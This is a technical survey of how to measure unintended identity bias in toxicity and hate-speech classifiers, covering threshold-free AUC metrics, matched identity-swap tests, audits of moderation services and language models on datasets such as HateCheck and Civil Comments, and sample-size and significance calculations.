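Chance and Chang also added a line to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed. The predicted probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They call this a uniform shift that did not help the model tell the two apart, but the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, so the average scores moved apart a little. The added line also makes it easier for real abuse to get through.

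Giving a classifier information about the speaker may create new errors. When *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added explicit statements or implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, four language models reversed some of their hate-speech decisions.

### How items end up in a slice

Human annotators are the most flexible way to decide which items belong in each slice. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, collected 1.8 million online comments with toxicity labels and had crowdworkers mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. The crowdworkers could recognize indirect references such as "people who do not believe in any god". The researchers used a model to preselect some of these comments, to avoid paying for annotation of many that mentioned no identity, so the slices may contain too many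 mentions of the kind that model recognized.

A word list is easy to apply and gives the same result every time, but it misses indirect references and matches irrelevant text, such as "black coffee" in a search for "black".

Researchers mostly use another classifier to label dialect. Davidson and colleagues used a language model built from 59 million geolocated tweets matched to census data on who lived there. They kept only users whose tweets averaged at least 80% in one group's language. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) uses the same kind of model, but in some experiments labels each tweet with its most probable dialect. The 80% rule produces cleaner slices but leaves out people who switch between dialects. Neither rule identifies an author's race, since not all Black Americans use African American English and some other people do.

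Random mistakes in assigning items to slices make gaps look smaller. Suppose the FPR is 20% on texts that mention a group and 5% on other texts. If 30% of the benign items in the group's slice don't belong there, the measured FPR is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 15.5%. Systematic mistakes can make a gap look larger. Davidson and colleagues warn that the words their dialect model used to recognize AAE may overlap with words the abuse datasets associate with harm. In that case, the slice would contain unusually many tweets that the classifiers are likely to flag.

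### Comparing a subgroup with the background

An FPR gap between a slice and the background depends on the threshold. Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, therefore proposed five metrics that need no threshold. Three of them are AUROCs, which they call AUCs, computed on different combinations of items:

| Metric | Harmful items from | Benign items from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
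| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | The classifier confuses harmful and benign items within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Background | Subgroup | Benign subgroup items score too high, so false alarms are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Subgroup | Background | Harmful subgroup items score too low, so misses are likely |

The other two, the average equality gaps, compare items that have the same label:

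- Positive gap = 1/2 − P(a random harmful background item scores higher than a random harmful subgroup item)
- Negative gap = the same formula with benign items

Tied scores count as half. Both gaps range from −0.5 to 0.5 and are positive when the subgroup's scores tend to be higher. Borkan and colleagues also give the gap as an integral, but the printed integral has the opposite sign. The version above matches their results.

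Here is an example with 16 items:

| | Benign scores | Harmful scores |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Subgroup | 0.2, 0.5, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 |

Within the subgroup, every harmful item scores higher than every benign one, so the subgroup AUC is 1.0. The BNSP AUC is also 1.0. For the BPSN AUC, we compare the subgroup's benign items with the background's harmful ones, which gives 16 pairs. The benign item at 0.65 scores higher than one harmful item (0.6), and the one at 0.75 scores higher than two (0.6 and 0.7). In the other 13 pairs, the harmful item scores higher, so the BPSN AUC is 13/16, or 0.81.

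A threshold of 0.55 separates the background's harmful and benign items perfectly, but it flags half of the subgroup's benign items. Raising it to 0.78 removes these false alarms but misses half of the background's harmful items. Each group has a threshold that makes no errors, but no single threshold works for both. The subgroup AUC does not reflect this problem, and the AUROC on all 16 items is still 0.95.

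The positive gap is 0.31 and the negative gap is 0.34, so the classifier gives the subgroup higher scores whether or not the items are harmful.

Borkan and colleagues found the same pattern in the first version of Perspective's toxicity model, using short test sentences generated from templates. For sentences with the word "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 but the BPSN AUC was 0.43, so a benign sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic background sentence more often than not. Retraining on additional benign examples raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91 in a later version. On real comments, it helped mainly with short ones.

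For "black", the BPSN AUC was 0.99 or higher in both versions, but the negative gap rose from 0.26 to 0.32. Benign sentences with that word scored higher than other benign sentences, though rarely as high as toxic ones. These higher scores would cause false alarms only at a low threshold. If a subgroup's scores are more spread out than the background's but harmful and benign items still don't overlap, none of the five metrics detects the difference.

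#### Why Jigsaw gave up pinned AUC

Jigsaw's earlier metric, pinned AUC, is the AUROC on a mix of the subgroup's items and an equal number drawn at random from the whole test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* that it is a weighted average of four AUROCs: background, subgroup, BPSN and BNSP. The weights depend on how many harmful and benign items each group has.

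In the example above, the mixture's AUC is 0.95 if we draw the other half from the background alone. With the same score distributions, and therefore the same bias, it would be 0.99 if 90% of the subgroup's items were harmful and 0.90 if only 10% were. In Jigsaw's own test, deleting half of the benign sentences with the word "gay" raised the old Perspective model's pinned AUC for that word from 0.87 to 0.91.

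Hartmann and colleagues still used pinned AUC in 2025 and called it the most reliable threshold-free metric for comparing groups. They balanced harmful and benign items within each group, which removes the distortion. But pinned AUC still does not distinguish likely false alarms from likely misses, as BPSN and BNSP do.

### Three training methods on Civil Comments

The comment dataset from Borkan and colleagues became a standard test set called Civil Comments. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, May 2026) uses it to compare three ways of training the same classifier. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all comments. Reweighting counts comments from rare groups more heavily. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) keeps shifting weight toward the group with the highest loss.

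The table includes expected calibration error (ECE) on the background. The extra ECE is the difference between each identity group and the background.

| Measure | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC, lowest to highest of eight groups | 0.764 to 0.912 | 0.822 to 0.972 | 0.839 to 0.938 |
| BNSP AUC, comments mentioning white people | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
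| ECE on the background | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Extra ECE, lowest to highest of eight groups | 0.029 to 0.134 | 0.049 to 0.232 | −0.014 to 0.027 |
| Benign comments mentioning white people that scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

No method is best on every measure. Ordinary training has the highest overall AUC but the lowest BPSN AUC for every group. Its BPSN AUC is lowest for comments mentioning Black people and highest for comments mentioning Christians. Reweighting improves BPSN AUC the most for seven of the eight groups, but it lowers BNSP AUC and widens the calibration gaps. Group DRO nearly removes the calibration gaps, but only because its scores are badly calibrated for every group.

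The last row matters most for a product that removes comments automatically. Reweighting raised the BPSN AUC for comments mentioning white people from 0.780 to 0.884, but the number of benign ones that received very high scores also rose, from about 1 to about 19 out of roughly 180. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reweighting, because a tester would normally set a separate threshold for each model. Even so, a better BPSN AUC does not guarantee fewer false alarms at the threshold in use.

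The methods also differ in how well they work with human review. With ordinary training, sending the least certain 30% of comments to reviewers cut the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. But on comments mentioning white people, the error rate never fell below 14%, because many of the errors had high-confidence scores. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as more comments went to reviewers.

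Surana considers reweighting the more defensible choice in practice. That seems reasonable if people review the flags, but less so for automatic removal at a high threshold.

The study has several weaknesses. The model, DistilBERT, is small and old, and its AUC fell to 0.564 on another dataset. The slices range from 83 comments mentioning Jewish people to 566 mentioning women. They must overlap, because the eight slices add up to 2,427 comments and only 1,783 lie outside the background, although Surana writes that each comment counts only for the first identity it mentions. The background may also contain comments that mention identities. Only a quarter of the original comments have identity labels, so unless Surana filtered for these, nobody checked most of the background for such mentions.

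Small slices also inflate ECE. If four comments in a bin have an average score of 0.4, the share of harmful ones can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so the gap is at least 0.1 even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. This barely affects the background, which has 18,217 comments. Some of the calibration gaps under ordinary training, such as the 0.134 on 83 comments, could be mostly noise. The gap of 0.232 under reweighting, on 276 comments, is probably too large to be mostly noise.

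### Equal precision or equal false-positive rates

Some fairness goals conflict even with perfect data. In Civil Comments, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention gay people. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 on two groups with these prevalences. The last column shows the FPR the second group would need to match the first group's precision with the TPR unchanged.

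| Per 1,000 comments | 8% harmful | 28% harmful, equal FPR | 28% harmful, equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 280 | 280 |
| True positives | 64 | 224 | 224 |
| False positives | 46 | 36 | 161 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

With equal error rates, a flag is correct 58% of the time in one group and 86% in the other. Making precision equal would require different false positive rates. The classifier would have to either flag 22% of the second group's benign comments, which would lower that group's precision to 58%, or flag only about 1% of the first group's, which would raise its precision to 86%.

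Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relationship, where p is prevalence:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and TPR but different prevalence, their FPRs must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives. Chouldechova studied a score that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Its precision was similar for Black and white defendants, but 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so unequal error rates were unavoidable.

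Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores without thresholds. If scores are calibrated within each group, the two groups can have the same average score for harmful items and the same average score for benign items only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect. All three conditions can approximately hold only if one of these exceptions nearly holds.

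*Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) shows that equal accuracy usually conflicts with equal error rates too. In the example with equal FPR and TPR, accuracy is 93.8% for the first group and 90.8% for the second.

Researchers disagree about which goal to compromise on. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal FPR as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt this measure is that a group's FPR depends partly on how many of its benign texts are borderline.

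Equal FPR still seems the better default for moderation. A false alarm harms the person who wrote a benign comment, and the FPR is the average risk that a benign comment gets flagged. Precision matters more to the reviewers who work through the flags. It also depends on the share of each group's test comments that are violating, which may reflect how researchers collected the data more than what people post.

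### Worst group, largest gap or average

Eight groups and several metrics produce too many numbers to rank classifiers by, so researchers often summarize them. The choice of summary can change the winner, as it does for Surana's BPSN AUCs:

| Summary of BPSN AUC | Ordinary | Reweighted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight groups | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.887 |
| Worst group | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 |
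| Largest gap (best group minus worst) | 0.148 | 0.150 | 0.099 |

Reweighting has the best average, while Group DRO has the best worst-group result and the smallest gap between the best and worst groups. Reweighting improved the result for every group, but its gap is no smaller than that of ordinary training because the best group improved about as much as the worst. A gap can also shrink because the best group's result gets worse, so it is a poor target on its own.

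Average accuracy can hide a serious failure on one subgroup. Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English and tested it on six varieties of English, with harmful and benign prompts as separate groups. Its accuracy averaged 95% but was 68% on the worst group. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, worst-group accuracy rose above 99%. The fix may be harder in practice, because the harmful and benign prompts came from different datasets and the filter may have learned to tell the datasets apart.

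The worst group's score is the most useful single number for someone who wants to avoid serious harm to any group. It is also the noisiest, because the lowest score among several small slices is often partly due to chance. In Surana's study, that score comes from 146 comments that mention Black people. A report should therefore give every group's score and size so that readers can compute the summary they prefer.

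## Measuring false positives on identity mentions with matched sentences

If a classifier has a higher false-positive rate (FPR) on comments that mention a group, matched sentences can show whether the group's name is the reason. These sentences are identical except for the group they mention.

In their 2018 paper *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw tested toxicity classifiers on artificial sentences containing common identity terms and on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Borkan and colleagues summarize the finding as toxicity models wrongly associating the names of frequently attacked groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", with toxicity. A harmless sentence that contains one of these names can therefore get a high toxicity score.

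Dixon and colleagues showed that imbalanced training data can cause this bias. If nearly every training comment containing "Muslim" is abusive, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word as a sign of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar imbalance in HateXplain, a collection of online posts. About 85% of the sentences they found with neutral identity terms had a hate speech label, and for terms referring to Muslims the share was 97%.

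### Where the benign sentences come from

The simplest tests put different group names into short templates. Dixon and colleagues' set has 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, and a typical benign one is "Being gay is great." Template sentences are easy to produce, and their labels are rarely in doubt. But the sentences in this set average about five words, and good results on them may not carry over to longer comments, as Jigsaw found when it retrained Perspective.

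*HateCheck* (2020) covers more kinds of language. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organizations that deal with online hate, then designed 29 functional tests, each of which checks one ability. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Other harmless tests cover reclaimed slurs and counter-speech, in which someone quotes or refers to a hateful remark to condemn it. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. The researchers then removed the ambiguous sentences and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

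They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. The first four rows below show the share of harmless sentences that each system flagged, and the last row shows the share of hateful sentences it caught.

| HateCheck test | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral statements naming a group | 79.4% | 41.3% | 15.9% | 0% |
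| Positive statements naming a group | 78.3% | 47.1% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Explicit hatred of a group (caught) | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |

SiftNinja never flagged a neutral or positive statement about a group, but it missed 92% of the most explicitly hateful statements. A low false positive rate on identity mentions is therefore not very informative without a matching test on hateful sentences.

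HateCheck's main weakness is that its sentences are simple, averaging nine words. Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) consider many of them too generic to resemble real posts. For *GPT-HateCheck*, they had one language model write new test sentences and a second model check them. The new tests revealed classifier weaknesses that the original HateCheck would have missed.

ToxiGen is a large set of machine-written statements, some hateful and some benign, and much of the hate is implicit. Its labels are less reliable than HateCheck's. When Hartmann and colleagues read items that moderation services had misclassified, they often disagreed with ToxiGen's label or couldn't decide. The benign statements are also not matched across groups.

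Most of XSTest's harmless prompts look unsafe for reasons other than a group name, such as the word "kill". A guard model that flags these prompts is too strict, but these errors are weak evidence of how it handles identity mentions.

Naturally occurring comments are the most realistic test, but benign ones about a particular group can be scarce. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes many hate speech datasets as small and highly imbalanced across identity groups and labels. Hartmann and colleagues found 4,140 uses of Muslim-related terms in HateXplain, only about 120 of them in benign text.

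### Swapping the group in a fixed sentence

An identity swap combines the control of templates with a fair comparison between groups. It has five steps:

1. Write a sentence with a gap for the group, such as "I live with two ___", and decide whether it is harmful.
2. Check that this label is right for every group. A sentence built on a stereotype can change its meaning when the group changes.
3. Fill the gap with each group's name and change nothing else except grammar.
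4. Run the classifier on all versions with the same settings.
5. For each group, subtract the average error on the other groups' versions from the error on its own version, and average the result over all templates.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, call the result the group's excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the classifier is wrong about template t with group g in it, and 0 if it is right. With G groups and T templates,

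excess error of g = (1/T) × Σ over templates t of [e(t, g) − (1/(G − 1)) × Σ over other groups h of e(t, h)]

On benign templates this is the excess FPR, and on hateful ones it is the excess miss rate. Suppose a classifier flags "I live with two ___" for Muslims and trans people but not for five other groups:

| Version | Error | Average error on the other six | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 1 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
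| Trans people | 1 | 1/6 | 0.83 |
| Each of the other five groups | 0 | 2/6 | −0.33 |

The excess errors of the seven groups always add up to zero, so the measure only compares the groups with each other. A classifier that flags all seven versions has an excess error of 0 for every group, even though it is wrong every time. Testers should therefore report the ordinary FPR as well.

The choice of groups also affects the result. HateCheck's templates name only groups that are common targets of hate. If a classifier flagged a sentence about each of these groups but not the same sentence about men, straight people or Christians, the excess errors would still be 0. To detect that bias, the tester has to swap in majority groups too.

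### Four language models on 421 templates

Wang and Song used 421 HateCheck templates, 325 hateful and 96 non-hateful. Each has a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants, which makes 2,947 sentences. In September 2026, they had four language models from Chinese companies label the sentences: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The models also labeled the rest of HateCheck. On the full set, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on non-hateful sentences) was between 0.953 and 0.966.

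#### False alarms on statements about Black people

GLM flagged 10.4% of all non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 matched templates, its excess false positive rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points. The 95% bootstrap interval, which shows how much this result varies when the templates are resampled, was 0.2 to 7.8 points.

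The difference comes mostly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. GLM made 13 false alarms on statements about Black people, 8 of them on reclaimed slurs. Its false alarm rate of 10.4% implies 125 such statements, 96 in the matched set and 29 outside it. Because the reclaimed slurs are outside the matched set, GLM flagged at least 8 of those 29 statements (28%) but at most 5 of the 96 matched ones (5%).

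Wang and Song conclude that the differences in false alarms largely vanish once the sentences are matched. This is too strong for GLM, where roughly a third to a half of the gap remains. The 3.6 points are a difference between groups, so we should compare them with the original gap rather than with the 10.4% rate. That gap was between 6.8 and 10.4 points, depending on the other groups' average.

The remaining difference is 3.5 extra flags on 96 sentences and could be partly chance. With so few non-hateful templates, one flag changes a group's rate by about one point, so the study could easily miss a real gap of a point or two.

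The models may also have seen HateCheck in training, because its sentences and labels have been public for years. Such contamination could hide differences between groups, but Wang and Song do not discuss it.

#### Missed hate against women

Differences in missed hate persisted on the matched templates. Hy4's excess miss rate for women was 8.3 points, DeepSeek's was 4.4 and GLM's was 1.6. MiniMax's was 0.6 points, which could be chance. Röttger and colleagues had found that BERT models also misclassified more content aimed at women than at some other groups.

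The models' explanations suggest a reason. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but it classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the hate against women but classified at least some other groups correctly. The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its decisions, and Wang and Song treat them only as its stated criteria.

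Some of these sentences may change meaning slightly when the identity term is swapped. "Woman" is an everyday word for an individual, so "women like you" can express a personal grievance more naturally than "trans people like you". HateCheck labels both as hateful, and its annotators accepted the labels, but the first is more borderline. This can't explain the whole gap, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening."

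Wang and Song then repeated the test with HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, yet Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell only to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's to 2.6. Neither change was statistically significant. The effect was clearer for immigrants, whom the definition does not name. Hy4's excess miss rate for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list.

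### Audits that find more false alarms

Several audits report much more over-flagging than Wang and Song do. Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services in 2024. They used ToxiGen, HateXplain, Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of posts focused on stereotypes and implied insults. The table shows each service's FPR on all benign items, whether or not they mention a group.

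| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | SBIC | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 1.2% | 3.3% | 21.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.0% | 41.1% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 7.5% | 12.9% | 44.2% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 20.4% | 32.0% | 61.2% |
| Google | 39.1% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 76.8% |

Google's very high rates may come partly from how the researchers mapped its categories. They chose the categories that best fitted each dataset and took the highest score. Their list for Google includes topics that are not harmful in themselves, such as religion, health and finance. If these categories counted, a benign statement about Jewish people could register as hate speech because it is about religion. Counting such topics would also help explain why "tax" was among the words that contributed most to Google's false alarms on HateXplain.

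Hartmann and colleagues also ran an identity swap, with 34 pairs of words such as "gay" and "straight" or "Muslim" and "Christian". Unlike Wang and Song's, it compares minority groups with majority groups. It produced smaller and less consistent differences than the FPRs suggest:

- Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores of every service. The word "gay" had a particularly large effect, with an average increase of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.
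- Terms for Black people and women had small effects, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score.
- Google's scores barely changed when a Christian term replaced a Muslim one, despite its many false alarms on texts about Muslims. The researchers found this hard to reconcile, but it is what we would expect if a religion category had produced the flags.

These are differences in scores, so they cause false alarms only when they push a sentence over the threshold.

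#### Positive sentences about 125 groups

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, also varied the group named in otherwise fixed sentences. They tested seven systems on over 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups, including Muslims, veterans and anti-vaxxers. Of these sentences, 318,750 were positive, such as "All [group] are great people."

On positive sentences without slurs, most systems had mean scores below 0.02, while Perspective and the moderation service of the French company Mistral averaged about 0.1. Fasching and Lelkes call these means false positive rates, but a mean score only sets an upper limit on the share of sentences flagged, and the true share could be far lower. Mistral's service appears to flag texts that score above 0.629, so with a mean of 0.1 it can flag at most 0.1/0.629, or 16%, of the sentences. OpenAI's service seems to use a threshold of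 0.40, so a mean below 0.02 limits its rate to 5%.

Some of these flags would not be errors. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, and many platforms would want to remove praise for the Klan. The service's average score of more than 0.1 on positive sentences about blind people is harder to justify.

The systems disagreed much more when a positive sentence contained a slur. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes consider such sentences implicit hate, so they count a high score as correct. Under a policy that allows reclaimed slurs, some of those high scores could be false positives.

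#### Twitch's chat filter

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch, by sending messages to private streams. AutoMod flagged only about 2% of ToxiGen's benign statements, but it also flagged only 7% of the hateful ones, so the low FPR reflects how little it flagged overall.

For another test, the researchers picked 20 sensitive expressions from SBIC, none of them slurs, and had GPT-4o write sentences that use them in educational or empowering ways. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when the intent is clearly empowering. The researchers chose expressions that were likely to cause trouble, so these rates don't estimate how often AutoMod flags ordinary identity mentions. The result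 also depends on only 20 expressions, however many sentences GPT-4o wrote.

AutoMod seems to react to particular words more than to meaning. The researchers replaced the group names with slurs in 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and it then caught all of them.

#### Language models with a written policy

Newer systems also over-flag. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) gave language models a written policy and tested them on HateXplain, SBIC and a set of contract clauses. They then added a short list of rules learned from 240 to 480 labeled examples, with exceptions checked before violations. This reduced the false positive rate on subgroups by up to 24.1 percentage points, so the original rate must have been at least 24.1% in at least one test.

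However, their main measure also counts a false positive when a model classified a milder violation as the most severe category, so some of these false positives are not flags on harmless posts.

### Different texts or different systems

Hartmann and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two explanations, because all five services classified the same four datasets. Each service's FPR is 36 to 45 points higher on HateXplain than on ToxiGen. On each dataset, the best and worst services differ by 36 to 55 points. The choice of text and the choice of service therefore seem to matter about equally. Without Google, whose rates may be inflated, the gap between services shrinks to 15–23 points, and the choice of text matters more.

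The researchers also read a sample of the false alarms on ToxiGen and HateXplain and recorded the apparent cause of each. The table combines some of their categories and leaves out a few others, such as dialect and swearing.

| Apparent cause | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic without endorsement | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
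| Harmless or reclaimed use of a slur | 22% | 23% | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Label doubtful: researchers found the text hateful or were unsure | 13% | 23% | 20% | 11% | 24% |

For every service except Google, slurs and counter-speech together account for at least as many false alarms as neutral mentions. An audit with many texts containing slurs or counter-speech will therefore find far more over-flagging than one with simple sentences about groups. Between 11% and 24% of the false alarms may not be errors. But neutral mentions make up 15% or more of false alarms for four of the five services, so test composition does not fully explain the over-flagging. The shares are approximate because the two researchers who assigned the causes agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.61).

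HateCheck allows a more direct comparison of old and new systems. In 2020, Perspective flagged 16% of HateCheck's neutral statements about groups, 46% of its positive ones and 84% of its counter-speech with quotations. In 2026, GLM flagged at most 3.6% of all non-hateful statements about each group other than Black people. A difference this large on largely the same sentences must come from the systems, although GLM may have done better partly because it had seen HateCheck in training.

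The studies therefore disagree much less than they appear to. Wang and Song tested recent language models on short sentences without group-specific slurs, where we would expect the fewest false positives. The audits mostly tested older services on messier text. Nobody has yet run both kinds of system on both kinds of text, so we can't say exactly how much of the difference comes from the systems and how much from the text.

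### Language that cannot be swapped

Matched sentences work only for language that fits every group. A reclaimed slur loses its meaning when the group changes, so Wang and Song's matched set could not include any. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents.

Matched sentences that leave out language such as reclaimed slurs can test whether a classifier reacts to a group's name, but not whether members of that group lose more harmless posts. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary benign posts, whatever group they mention, and 60% of benign posts with reclaimed slurs. If 5% of one group's benign posts contain reclaimed slurs, the FPR for that group is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 4%. That is four times the rate for a group that uses none, but the excess error on matched sentences is zero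 because they contain no reclaimed slurs.

Wang and Song acknowledge this drawback. They describe the flags on reclaimed slurs as over-policing of a group's own way of speaking, and distinguish this from unequal treatment of identical statements. Although the distinction makes no difference to someone whose post disappears, it is useful to a developer because the two problems need different fixes.

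The identity group in counter-speech can be swapped to make matched sentences, but the comparison can still understate the harm. MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate speech to challenge it. The errors were spread evenly across the groups, so they add almost nothing to any group's excess error. But the groups that face the most abuse probably have the most reason to quote it and respond.

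The unmatched rate is also a poor estimate of the harm, because it depends on how many difficult sentences the test's designers happened to include. Suppose GLM flagged 8 of the 29 unmatched statements about Black people and 5 of the 96 matched ones. If HateCheck had twice as many unmatched statements and GLM erred at the same rates, its FPR for Black people would be 21/154, or 13.6%, instead of 10.4%.

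It is better to report separately whether a classifier treats group names differently and how it handles language that some groups use more than others. The matched templates test the first. A second set, with reclaimed slurs and counter-speech that members of each group have judged, tests the other. To estimate how many harmless posts each group would lose, a platform would also need to sample its own traffic and measure how often such language occurs.

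## Sample sizes and significance tests for small differences

Gaps of a few points between groups or classifiers are common, and chance alone can produce them. For example, GLM's excess false-positive rate on matched statements about Black people equaled about 3.5 extra flags on 96 sentences. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. A gap is conventionally called significant if p is below 0.05. Power is the probability that the test detects a real gap of a given size, and testers usually aim for 80%.

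### How many benign items a subgroup needs

Only benign items can produce false positives, so the sample size for a subgroup's false positive rate (FPR) is its number of benign items. If a slice has 500 comments and 400 are harmful, the sample size for its FPR is 100.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning such comparisons. If two groups have FPRs f₁ and f₂, and equal numbers of benign items, each group needs

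n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The gap is squared, so small gaps need very large samples:

| FPRs to tell apart | Benign items per group |
|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 138 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |
| 5% and 6% | about 8,200 |

In Civil Comments, 28% of comments mentioning gay people are toxic, so a tester would need about 600 comments from this subgroup to get 432 benign ones. A larger background reduces the number of benign subgroup items needed, but even with unlimited background items at an FPR of 5%, a subgroup with an FPR of 10% still needs about 280.

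A classifier that produces no false positives on a slice may still have a true false positive rate (FPR) above zero there. If its true FPR is 1%, it has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 benign items (0.99³⁰⁰). The rule of three, which comes from medicine, puts the upper 95% limit on the error rate at 3/n after no errors in n items, or about 1% for 300 items. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts the minimum for ruling out a 1% rate at 299 items. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so a classifier with a true FPR of 1% on such prompts would have an 8% chance of producing no false positives.

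When there are a few errors, the usual interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. On small samples it is often too narrow, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate f, the Wilson interval is

[f + z²/2n ± z√(f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 2 flags on 12 benign items, the usual 95% interval for the flag rate runs from −4% to 38%, which includes impossible negative values. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 5% to 45%.

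### Two classifiers on the same items

When two classifiers process the same items, they tend to fail on the same difficult ones. A test that treats their results as two separate samples ignores this overlap and counts the shared difficulty as noise. Suppose classifiers A and B both label 1,000 items:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 820 | 40 |
| A wrong | 20 | 120 |

A's accuracy is 86% and B's is 84%. An unpaired test uses only these two percentages and the sample size, and gives a p-value of about 0.2. McNemar's test uses only the 60 items on which exactly one classifier is right. If the two were equally accurate, we would expect a split of about 30 to 30. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is

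(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 20)² / 60 = 6.67

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01. When b + c is small, an exact calculation from coin-flip probabilities is safer. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact calculation when b + c is below 25.

Pairing also reduces the sample a tester needs. Detecting this 2-point difference with 80% power takes about 1,170 shared items, using the power formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). An unpaired comparison would take about 5,000 items per classifier.

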